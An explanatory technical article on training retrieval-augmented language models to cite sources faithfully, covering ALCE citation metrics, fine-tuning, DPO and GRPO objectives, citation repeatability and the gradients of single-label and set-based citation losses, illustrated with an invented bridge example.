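# Training language models to cite fixed sources and stay faithful to them: citation losses, entailment penalties and what they achieve

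## Answers with citations and how models are trained to write them

In retrieval-grounded generation, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages from a collection of documents and places them in a language model's input before the model answers a question. Facebook introduced the concept under the name RAG in 2020 (Cheng, Luo et al., *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2025), and Google's REALM system took a similar approach at about the same time. Without retrieval, a language model can use only what training stored in its parameters, so it has no access to last week's documents or a company's private ones.

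Many of these systems also write the number of the supporting passage after a sentence, so that a reader can look it up. Instructions alone produce citations of uneven quality, so researchers train models to cite. One training signal is how much probability the model gives to the right citations. Another is whether a second model, called an entailment checker, classifies the sentences as supported by the passages.

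### From a question to a cited answer

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) set out the task in a form that several later systems adopted. Its benchmark, ALCE, splits a document collection into 100-word passages, short enough for a person to check and for several to fit in a model's input. Wikipedia alone gives 21 million of them. A retriever ranks the passages for each question. The prompt contains an instruction, the top-ranked passages (typically five, each numbered) and the question. The model ends each sentence of its answer with up to three citation markers, such as [2]. ALCE treats every sentence as one claim, a statement that someone can check on its own.

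An invented example shows the parts. Someone asks: when did Harrow Bridge open, and who designed it? The retriever returns three passages.

- [1] "Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1932."
- [2] "Ada Lin designed Harrow Bridge; construction began in 1929."
- [3] "The Harrow ferry stopped in 1932, when the new Harrow Bridge opened."

A good answer would be "Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 [1]. Ada Lin designed Harrow Bridge [2]." The first sentence could cite [3] instead, because [1] and [3] both give the opening date. Only [2] names the designer. Passage [2] also mentions 1929, so a model could easily confuse the two dates and write that the bridge opened in 1929, citing [2].

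Models often made mistakes of this sort when Gao and colleagues tested them in 2023. On ELI5, a set of "why" and "how" questions from a Reddit forum, the cited passages did not fully support about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, but one comparison from the same tests is still relevant to training. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, citations fully supported only about 11 per cent of the sentences from the original LLaMA-13B, compared with 51 per cent for Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on instructions. The original LLaMA models could copy facts from the passages, but they cited the wrong source or none at all.

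### Probability and loss

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. A marker such as [2] is also a token, or a short run of them. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything that stands before. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

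Here $x$ is the question with its passages, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters.

Products of this kind become tiny very fast. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the case of a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, in which a blind guess has a probability of 1/32,000 at every step. The natural logarithm of that number is −10.37, which is easier to handle, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Because the logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, the parameters that maximise one also maximise the other. A minus sign in front gives a quantity to minimise, the negative log-likelihood:

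$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the model gives the marker [2] a probability of 0.6 after "Ada Lin designed Harrow Bridge". If [2] is the labelled citation, this position adds −ln 0.6, or 0.51, to the loss. It would add 2.30 at a probability of 0.1 and 0.01 at 0.99. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the total loss.

### Three ways to train

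Supervised fine-tuning minimises the negative log-likelihood on example answers. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is the same loss used in the model's original training on general text, but fine-tuning uses far less data and makes smaller adjustments. The loss excludes prompt tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions and passages. The hard part of citation training is finding example answers with correct markers. *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023) creates them with a framework called AGREE. For each question, AGREE samples several answers from the model before fine-tuning and uses an entailment checker to find the passage that best supports each sentence. If the support clears a threshold, it attaches that passage as a citation.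 It then fine-tunes the model on the answer with the highest average support, so it needs no reference answers. For Google's text-bison model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the share of fully supported sentences rose from 52.1 per cent with prompting to 67.9 per cent with AGREE.

Fine-tuning of this kind shows the model only what to imitate. Preference optimisation adds examples of what to avoid. Each training item contains a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$. The older procedure first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer and then optimises the language model against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They started from the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer depends only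 on the difference between the two answers' scores. They then showed that the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores. The resulting loss, known as DPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

averaged over all pairs. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy. The score $s(y)$ is positive when the model in training gives the answer a higher probability than the frozen copy does. If the two models start out identical, both scores are 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. It falls as the gap between the two answers widens in favour of the preferred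 one. A pair for citation training might be "Ada Lin designed Harrow Bridge" followed by [2] in one answer and by [3] in the other. Trust-Align, a collection of about 19,000 such comparisons, has dispreferred answers that cite wrongly, invent facts or refuse to answer without good reason.

Both methods can run on a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes fresh answers during training, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The detour through scores is necessary because text consists of discrete tokens. A checker's verdict on a finished sentence does not vary smoothly with the model's parameters, so nobody can differentiate it the way one differentiates a log-probability. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question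 and compares them with one another. If answer $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers to the Harrow Bridge question, and each earns half a point for every correct claim with a correct citation. The rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.354, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first answer more probable and the last one less probable. GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline, whereas an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to provide one, usually about as large as the model. GRPO keeps the older algorithm's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in a single update, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

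The basic version of GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If one of the two middling answers above cites the date correctly and the designer wrongly, both citation markers get the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each step of an answer separately, which in principle suits citations better. When all the answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero. As *RePO* (2025) points out, this happens most with very easy or very hard questions. A model that already answers the Harrow Bridge question perfectly every time gets no reward signal from it. Larger groups make a tie less likely but need more computation. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, while *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025), which applied GRPO to cited answers, used eight. *OR Else* (2026) notes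 that GRPO is also biased towards longer answers, which a later variant called Dr. GRPO is designed to correct.

### Entailment and the ALCE scores

Rewarding a model for good citations requires a definition of support. The usual definition comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. The passage itself can be false, so if [1] were a misprint and the bridge had opened in 1933, [1] would still entail that it opened in 1932. A passage can share words with a claim without entailing it. For example, [2] contains both "Harrow Bridge" and "1929" but does not entail that the bridge opened in 1929.

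Gao and colleagues define the checker as a function $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$ that returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. In ALCE this function is TRUE, a model with 11 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned on inference datasets. ALCE computes two scores from TRUE's outputs, so any mistakes in those outputs can affect the scores.

Citation recall measures whether the cited passages fully support each sentence in an answer. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined into one text, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's recall is the average of its sentence scores.

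Citation precision penalizes irrelevant citations. A citation is irrelevant if it cannot support its sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations still support it without that citation. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. An answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

A flawed answer might read, "Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 [1][2]. Ada Lin designed Harrow Bridge [3]." Passages [1] and [2] together entail the first sentence. Passage [3] contains nothing about a designer, so the second sentence is unsupported and recall is 1/2. The results for the three citations are as follows.

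| Citation | Entails its sentence alone? | Do the other citations suffice without it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1], first sentence | yes | no | 1 |
| [2], first sentence | no | yes | 0 |
| [3], second sentence | no | no other citation | 0 |

Precision is therefore 1/3. If the first sentence had cited [1][3] and the second [2], both scores would be 1, because [1] and [3] each entail the date alone. Gao and colleagues allowed this redundancy deliberately, reasoning that people often cite several sources for an important claim. The first sentence would therefore score perfectly with [1], [3], or both.

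The precision rule can wrongly mark a citation as irrelevant when the cited passage supports only part of a sentence. For example, the sentence "Harrow Bridge, which Ada Lin designed, opened in 1932 [1][2][3]" might cite two passages that support only the date, [1] and [3], and one that supports only the designer, [2]. Because [2] and either of the others together entail the whole sentence, the rule marks both [1] and [3] as irrelevant, and precision drops to 1/3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the checker cannot detect partial support and that precision comes out lower than human annotators would put it. When they compared the checker with human annotators, agreement was substantial for recall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.698, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and moderate for precision (0.525).

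### The general objective

High citation scores do not make a good answer. When Gao and colleagues tested a "system" that simply returned the top-ranked passage and cited it, the citation scores were almost perfect; only ALCE's separate measure of fluency exposed the trick. In the Harrow Bridge case, "The Harrow ferry stopped in 1932 [3]" would earn full recall and full precision while answering neither part of the question. An objective for training cited answers therefore needs a term for the answer itself beside the terms for its sources. In words, its general form is:

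total loss = (weight × answer term) + (weight × citation loss) + (weight × faithfulness penalty)

The answer term is low when the model answers the question well. The citation loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the labelled citations, such as [2] after the sentence on Ada Lin. The faithfulness penalty grows as the entailment checker finds less of the answer supported by the passages. The developer chooses each term's weight, and a weight of zero removes the term.

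Published systems implement parts of this form. Ground-GRPO, by Sim and colleagues, gives 0.5 points for a statement that contains a correct answer, then adds 0.5 if the statement's citation is correct and subtracts 0.5 if it is not. It also gives points for correct formatting. These are rewards to maximise, so the signs are the reverse of those in a loss. An entailment checker determines whether the citation is correct, and no term rewards the probability of a labelled marker. AGREE's fine-tuning instead raises the probability of particular citations along with the rest of the answer. An entailment checker attaches those citations and selects the best-supported answer before fine-tuning begins, but its results add no penalty to the loss.

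## What it means for citations to be deterministic, correct and faithful

"Citation determinism" has no settled meaning. It could refer to any of three properties:

- Repeatability: the same question and the same passages give the same citations on every run.
- Concentration: the model gives almost all of its probability to one source.
- Resolution: every citation points to a passage that the retriever returned. With three passages on Harrow Bridge, a marker [4] would not resolve.

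A system can have one of these properties without the others. If a model picks [1], [2] or [3] at random, every citation resolves to a listed source, but two runs agree only a third of the time.

*Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (Panda, 2026) uses the term "citation determinism penalty" for a drop in similarity between programs that a model writes in separate sessions when it has to cite requirements. Two language models wrote programs from specifications in which every requirement had an ID. In one condition, each non-trivial line of code needed a comment citing its requirement. In the other, the models worked from the same specifications without citing anything. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the average similarity for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.745 without citations to 0.535 with them. For GLM-5-turbo, it fell from 0.644 to 0.510. Panda attributes the drop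 to the many places where a model can put a citation. But the study removed all comments, including the citations, before comparing the programs, so the code itself must have varied more too. The result doesn't show whether a model that answers questions cites the same sources each time.

The same study also tested resolution, using a script that flagged any requirement ID cited in the code but missing from the specification. It caught 86 to 88 per cent of the unrequested features that Panda had planted, with no false alarms. The planted lines were meant to carry invented IDs, which made them easy to catch, and the script missed lines that had no citation. A similar check on the Harrow Bridge answers would catch [4] but accept "Ada Lin designed Harrow Bridge [3]", although [3] contains nothing about a designer.

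### How often two runs agree

Suppose a model has written "Harrow Bridge opened in 1932" and is about to add a citation. It gives [1] a probability of 0.6, [2] a probability of 0.1 and [3] a probability of 0.3. If two runs sample the marker independently, the chance that they agree is the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$P(\text{agree}) = \sum_i p_i^2 = 0.6^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.46$$

Two people who ask the same question would therefore see the same citation less than half the time. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, both people would see [1].

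Developers can also choose a setting in between, without any training, by changing the temperature, $T$. The software divides the model's raw scores by $T$ before turning them into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.02 and 0.20, and agreement rises to 65 per cent.

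High agreement can also come from a consistent mistake. If the probabilities are 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02, two samples agree about 90 per cent of the time, but they nearly always cite [2], which does not give the opening date.

| Probabilities of [1], [2] and [3] | Two samples agree | A sampled citation is correct | Greedy decoding cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 46% | 90% | [1], correct |
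| 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 90% | 5% | [2], wrong |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 50% | 100% | [1] or [3], both correct |

Low repeatability does not always mean that citations are bad. In the last row, passages [1] and [3] both give the date, so a model that switches between them never cites a wrong passage, even though half of its pairs of runs cite different passages.

Measured repeatability also depends on the number of runs. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gives the example of a system that returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Three runs all agree 73 per cent of the time, but eight runs all agree only about 43 per cent of the time. A system tested three times can therefore look more repeatable than an identical system tested eight times.

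### Why citations change between runs

Training with a citation loss concentrates the model's probability on the labelled source, so sampled citations agree more often. Training can also make unresolvable markers rare, although software can rule them out completely by blocking any marker whose number is not in the prompt. Citations also vary because of the servers' arithmetic and the retriever, which are mostly outside the model's parameters.

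Because computers round numbers, (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on how many other requests are in the same batch. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, illustrate the effect with a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks a different word. The same could happen to two citation markers when [1] and [3] are almost tied. A larger gap between them would prevent this, but an earlier word in the answer could still change, and every later token, including the marker, depends on the words before it.

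Such differences can affect accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied by up to 9 per cent under greedy decoding when only the number of processors, their type and the batch size changed.

Engineers can remove much of this variation. In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs. After it switched to batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines whose results do not depend on the other requests in the batch, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, cite this experiment as evidence that repeatable output requires control over the whole serving set-up, not just a temperature setting. However, deterministic kernels usually run more slowly.

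A retriever can change the citations by returning different sources before the model writes anything. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two sets of sources with the Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. If one run cites [1] and [2] and another cites [2] and [3], they share one source out of three, so the similarity is 0.33.

Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, repeated 50 queries over a collection of 1,060 synthetic documents. BM25, which ranks documents by matching keywords, returned the same set for each query every time. A search that compares numerical representations of meaning, using an index called HNSW to find approximate matches, returned varying sets for 80 per cent of the queries, with an average similarity of 0.61. A model given those varying results could not cite the same passages every time,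 however well trained it was.

*TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems find and organise research papers, also suggests that retrieval makes results vary between runs. When the input was fixed, two of its scores had standard deviations of at most 0.43 and 2.07 percentage points across three runs for all 12 models. The scores varied more when the systems had to search for papers themselves.

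Even the order of the passages can matter, because it changes the prompt. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, kept the order fixed in their tests on financial documents. Their retriever sorts passages by relevance score and breaks ties by document section, then by passage ID.

### How much citations vary in practice

In the best-known test of supposedly deterministic settings, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at 0 and the random seed fixed. On some tasks, accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent between runs. The wording varied far more than the answers. When the prompt for college mathematics included example questions, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for half of the questions, but it did not write identical text in all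 ten runs for any of them. The tasks did not involve citations, but longer outputs were less stable, which matters for cited answers that run to several sentences.

When Atil and colleagues ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 also seemed to make it more stable. They suspected that the training had little to do with this, because a fine-tuned model is not shared with other customers, so their requests may have been the only ones running on it. All five models are now old, but Thinking Machines Lab later identified the same mechanism, the mixing of requests from different users.

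In one task, Khatchadourian and Franco asked models for cited answers from the annual reports of three American banks, with 16 runs per condition. At temperature 0, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B, gave identical answers every time. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 75 per cent of runs, Mistral Medium in 56 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B in 12.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.5 to 36 per cent for the last. They conclude that smaller models suit regulated work better, but the five models also differ in design, so the results cannot show that size was the cause. The comparison also required identical text, so a changed word counted as a difference even if every citation stayed the same.

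Commercial search systems vary much more, partly because they search the open web. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026), who works for the vendor IQRush, sent about 200 questions on each of three consumer topics to Gemini, SearchGPT and Perplexity once a day for nine days. The websites that each system cited for the same question on different days had a median Jaccard similarity of about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. Even the most consistent combination of system and topic cited the same set of websites in only 8 per cent of comparisons. Web pages can change over nine days, so Sielinski also repeated the questions on running gear every ten minutes for about four hours. The share of citations going to the leading websites still rose and fell, especially on Gemini.

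Much of this variation may arise before the model chooses what to cite. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT each of 80 questions 20 times and recorded the pages it retrieved and the pages it cited. Of the retrieved pages, 41 per cent appeared in only one of the 20 runs with GPT-5.3 Instant, and 45 per cent with GPT-5.5 Instant. The average similarity between two runs was about 0.30 in both settings. It rose to about 0.40 when they compared websites instead of pages, so some of the changes were between pages on the same site. ChatGPT rewrites each question before searching, and in the runs where the researchers could see the searches, neither setting ever used the user's exact words.

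The lowest citation overlap comes from a system that writes long reports. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The reports cited a median of 79 web pages each, but the median similarity between the citations of two reports was just over 0.01. The organisations, products and other named entities in the reports overlapped more, with a similarity of 0.12. The study tested only one prompt on one system, and it could not separate changes in retrieval from changes in writing. Different pages can also support the same claim, so an overlap near zero does not mean that the citations were wrong.

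In *Citation Drift*, Ram (2025) studied a different kind of instability, in which references change or disappear as a conversation goes on. Ram analysed 240 conversations about 36 scientific papers with four LLaMA models, one of which, LLaMA-4-Scout-17B, fabricated up to 85.6 per cent of its citations. These results do not measure repeatability on identical input, because each turn adds text to the model's input. The fabricated citations do fail to resolve, since they lead to no real source.

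### Faithfulness, correctness, reliance and truth

Stable citations can still be bad ones, and there are several ways for a citation to be bad. Answer faithfulness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support an answer's claims. Citation correctness is narrower and asks whether the passage cited for a claim supports that claim. With ALCE's checker $\phi$, the two averages over an answer's set of claims $C$ are

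$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \phi(E, c), \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \phi(K_c, c)$$

where $E$ is all the retrieved passages together and $K_c$ is the passages cited for claim $c$. The formula on the right is ALCE's citation recall.

Neither average is defined when an answer has no claims to check. Khatchadourian recommends reporting this instead of giving the answer a perfect score.

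Citation reliance is whether the model used the cited passage to produce the claim. Some researchers call this "citation faithfulness", which is easy to confuse with answer faithfulness. Truth is whether the claim matches the world, whatever the passages contain. The following cases show how some of these four properties can hold when others don't.

| Answer and what lies behind it | True? | Faithful? | Citation correct? | Relied on the cited passage? |
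|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harrow Bridge is made of steel [1]." It is, but no passage mentions the material. | yes | no | no | no |
| "Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 [1]." It opened in 1933, but the model copied a mistake in [1]. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 [1]." The date is right, but the model learned it in training and did not use [1]. | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 [2]." The date is right, but the model took it from [1]. | yes | yes | no | no |
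| "Harrow Bridge opened in 1929 [2]." The model confused the start of construction with the opening. | no | no | no | yes |

A model could produce any of these answers on every run, so determinism does not settle any of the four questions.

The sentence "Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 [1]" appears twice in the table, with different results for truth and reliance. An entailment checker receives the same sentence and passage both times, so it must give the same verdict. Researchers have to check whether the date is true against a source outside the retrieved passages. To test whether the model relied on [1], they have to intervene, for example by changing the date in [1] and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

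A citation loss can improve citation correctness if the labels are right, and a faithfulness penalty can improve how well the sources support the model's claims, as far as the checker recognises that support. Neither directly measures whether a claim is true or whether the model relied on the passage it cites. If a passage is wrong, both can reward the model for repeating the passage's mistake.

### Rerunning an answer or keeping a record

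The strongest demand for determinism comes from auditors. Khatchadourian and Franco argue that a bank may have to reproduce an AI-assisted decision for a regulator months or years later. They cite the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which asks for "consistent and traceable decision-making". Repeatability also saves work, because if two analysts ask the same question and get different citations, somebody has to check both sets. It helps developers too, since a test that passes one day and fails the next is hard to interpret when the software hasn't changed.

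Rerunning a system shows what it does today, but an auditor usually wants to know what it did at the time. Sulpovar and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that approves a supplier using an outdated version of a company's risk policy. Six months later, an auditor questions the approval. Suppose the company has since removed the old policy from its document collection. A perfectly deterministic agent would now retrieve the current policy and cite it correctly, so the rerun would hide the original mistake. With a stored record of the original answer and the policy version it relied on, the auditor would see that the agent had used an outdated policy.

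Ozturk and Aydiner distinguish generation determinism from record determinism. Generation determinism means that the system writes the same answer again. Record determinism means that specified checks on a stored record give the same result each time, without rerunning the model, as long as the record, the checking software and its other inputs stay the same. Their evidence is limited to a small in-house test in which two programs agreed on six checks for each of two synthetic records. They also stress that a complete, unaltered record can describe a wrong answer.

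*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) takes a similar view of business processes, arguing that a model's output may vary internally as long as the variation does not affect the process states that an organisation treats as authoritative. Khatchadourian and Franco emphasise repeatable output, but their system also logs prompts, responses, cited sources and document versions so that a reviewer can reconstruct a decision after the documents have changed.

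Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic output should not be the default goal. A language model defines a range of possible answers, and testing only the most probable one can hide rare failures. In the opening-date example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, greedy decoding always cites [1] and looks flawless, while sampling reveals that one citation in ten is wrong. Users who receive only greedy output might never see that mistake, but a slightly different question or passage could change the probabilities and expose it, so developers have good reason to test with repeated samples. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical outputs are valuable for debugging and for testing whether an update has broken something. Determinism seems better suited to those uses than to audits, which can rely on stored records.

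Khatchadourian recommends that those records include every attempt, including retries, along with the system's settings, its requests to outside tools and the full results. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show that a document has changed, but seeing how it changed requires the document itself. Keeping only the final decision would also hide differences in how the system reached it. In one of his tests, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data-processing problems three times each. It reached the same decision every time on 84 per cent of them, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26 per cent. Khatchadourian could not check whether evidence supported the outputs, because the logging software had rewritten the logs for cases with changing decisions and left the tool results empty.

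## The citation loss: raising the probability of the right sources

Anyone who fine-tunes a model on answers with citation markers already trains it to cite, because the markers are tokens and the negative log-likelihood covers every token of the answer. A separate citation loss takes the markers out of that sum so that a developer can give them their own weight. If $M$ is the set of positions that hold labelled citation tokens, the loss for the whole answer splits into two parts:

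$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \underbrace{-\sum_{t \notin M} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}_{\text{text}}\; \underbrace{-\sum_{t \in M} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}_{\mathcal{L}_{\text{cite}}}$$

As before, $x$ is the question with its passages and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. At a citation marker, $y_{<t}$ already includes the claim being cited, so the citation loss measures how well the model picks a source for a given claim.

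Markers get a separate weight mainly because they are rare. In a sentence of 30 tokens with one marker, 29 terms of the sum concern the wording. *ReCite* (2026) presents a system that finds where a text needs citations and then looks for sources. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, was fine-tuned to mark those places with the standard loss, it drifted towards predicting ordinary text everywhere. *ReCite* therefore gives the marker tokens a heavier weight, which increases the penalty for both missing and misplaced markers.

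A marker can also take up several tokens. Suppose the software splits [1] into an opening bracket, a number and a closing bracket, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 1. The marker's probability is their product, 0.57, and its loss is 0.56. A marker such as [12] may need a fourth token, and the extra factor can raise its loss for reasons unrelated to the source. Length normalisation divides the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.83.

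Normalisation also weakens the effect of the number, the only token that distinguishes the sources, because the brackets are almost certain whichever source the model picks. If [2] and [3] have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 at the number, their normalised scores are 0.46 and 0.66, and the scores for all three sources add up to nearly 2. The scores still rank the sources correctly, but they can't be read as the probability of citing each one. Giving each marker a single token avoids the problem, and *ReCite* adds its marker to the model's vocabulary for that reason.

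### One label when two passages are right

The model from the earlier example has written "Harrow Bridge opened in 1932" and gives [1], [2] and [3] probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Passages [1] and [3] both contain the opening date. If the label is [1], the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51.

To see what training does with this loss, let $z_i$ be the model's raw score for marker $i$. The probabilities come from the scores through the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, so the loss for the labelled marker $\ell$ is $-z_\ell + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The derivative of the second part with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$, and the first part contributes −1 for the labelled marker only:

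$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = \ell]$$

For the three markers this gives −0.4, +0.1 and +0.3. Training moves each score in the opposite direction, so [1] goes up and the other two go down. The score of [3] falls three times as fast as that of [2], although [3] gives the opening date and [2] does not. How fast an unlabelled source's score falls depends only on its probability, not on whether it supports the claim, and a good alternative usually has a higher probability than a bad one. One step of size 1 on the raw scores changes the probabilities to 0.741, 0.075 and 0.184.

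The loss is lowest when [1] has all the probability. Two runs then always agree, but partly because the loss penalizes a correct citation as if it were wrong.

### Counting every valid source

The alternative is to label the set $V$ of all valid sources and add up their probabilities before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{set}} = -\log \sum_{i \in V} p_i$$

With [1] and [3] both in the set, the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. Its derivative is $p_i$ for a source outside the set and $p_i - p_i / \sum_{k \in V} p_k$ for a source inside it, which gives −0.067 for [1], +0.1 for [2] and −0.033 for [3]. Training now raises the scores of both valid sources and lowers only the score of [2].

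The loss is 0.11 however the model divides the 0.9 between [1] and [3]. Two sampled citations agree 82 per cent of the time if [1] has all of it, and 41.5 per cent of the time if the two sources share it equally.

The gradient favours whichever valid source is already ahead, so the score of [1] rises twice as fast as that of [3]. Following the gradient from these three scores until the valid sources hold 99 per cent of the probability gives about 0.79 on [1] and 0.20 on [3], with agreement of about 66 per cent. But if the two sources start level, they stay level, and agreement never rises much above half. Any repeatability this loss produces is therefore incidental and depends on the model's starting scores.

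A third case can arise unintentionally. Suppose annotators label some sentences of this kind with the first valid passage they notice, and half of the examples end up with [1] and half with [3]. Each example uses the single-label loss, but together they teach the model to split its probability evenly between [1] and [3].

| Labels | Loss at 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | Derivative for [1], [2], [3] | Lowest loss | Agreement there |
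|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1] only | 0.51 | −0.40, +0.10, +0.30 | everything on [1] | 100% |
| [1] or [3], either counts | 0.11 | −0.07, +0.10, −0.03 | any split of [1] and [3] | 50 to 100% |
| [1] in half the examples, [3] in the rest | 0.86 | +0.10, +0.10, −0.20 | an equal split | 50% |

When several sources support a claim, training on a single label teaches the model to cite the same source each time only if the labels choose among the valid sources consistently. It also penalises the model for citing the other valid sources. Training on the full set of valid sources avoids this penalty and teaches the model to cite correctly, but doesn't determine which valid source it cites. A developer who wants citations to be both correct and deterministic needs a stated rule for choosing among valid sources, and can then use it to reduce each set to one label.

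The choice of rule matters because some rules depend on the order of the passages. "Cite the lowest-numbered valid passage" is easy to learn, but the numbers usually follow the retriever's ranking, so if the retriever swaps the bridge passage and the ferry passage, a model following the rule will cite a different document. "Prefer the official record to a newspaper" gives the same citation in either order, provided that the prompt shows who published each passage. AGREE attaches the passage with the highest entailment score, which is also a rule, but the model never sees those scores and two passages may be almost tied. Whatever the rule, citing [3] in the Harrow Bridge case breaks a convention without misleading the reader, so an evaluation should count such cases separately from unsupported citations.

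### Several citations, or none

The sentence "Harrow Bridge, which Ada Lin designed, opened in 1932" needs [2] and one of the other two passages. The order of the two markers doesn't matter to the reader, but it affects the loss because the model writes one after the other. If the model gives [1][2] a probability of 0.5 and [2][1] a probability of 0.3, a training example with [1][2] has a loss of 0.69. Adding the two probabilities before taking the negative logarithm gives a loss of 0.22.

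Summing over orders takes two terms for two citations and six for three. Sorting the markers in every training example is simpler and makes the output more repeatable, but it may discard information. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, found that for most of the models they tested, the first citation was correct more often than the last, so the order carried some information about confidence. A developer can also remove order from the loss by asking the model a separate yes-or-no question about each passage.

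The token after the last marker is also part of the decision, because a full stop there ends the citations. Buchmann and Gurevych's results suggest that models often get this decision wrong. When models answered questions that needed evidence from two to four paragraphs but failed to cite all of it, they typically wrote about one citation too few.

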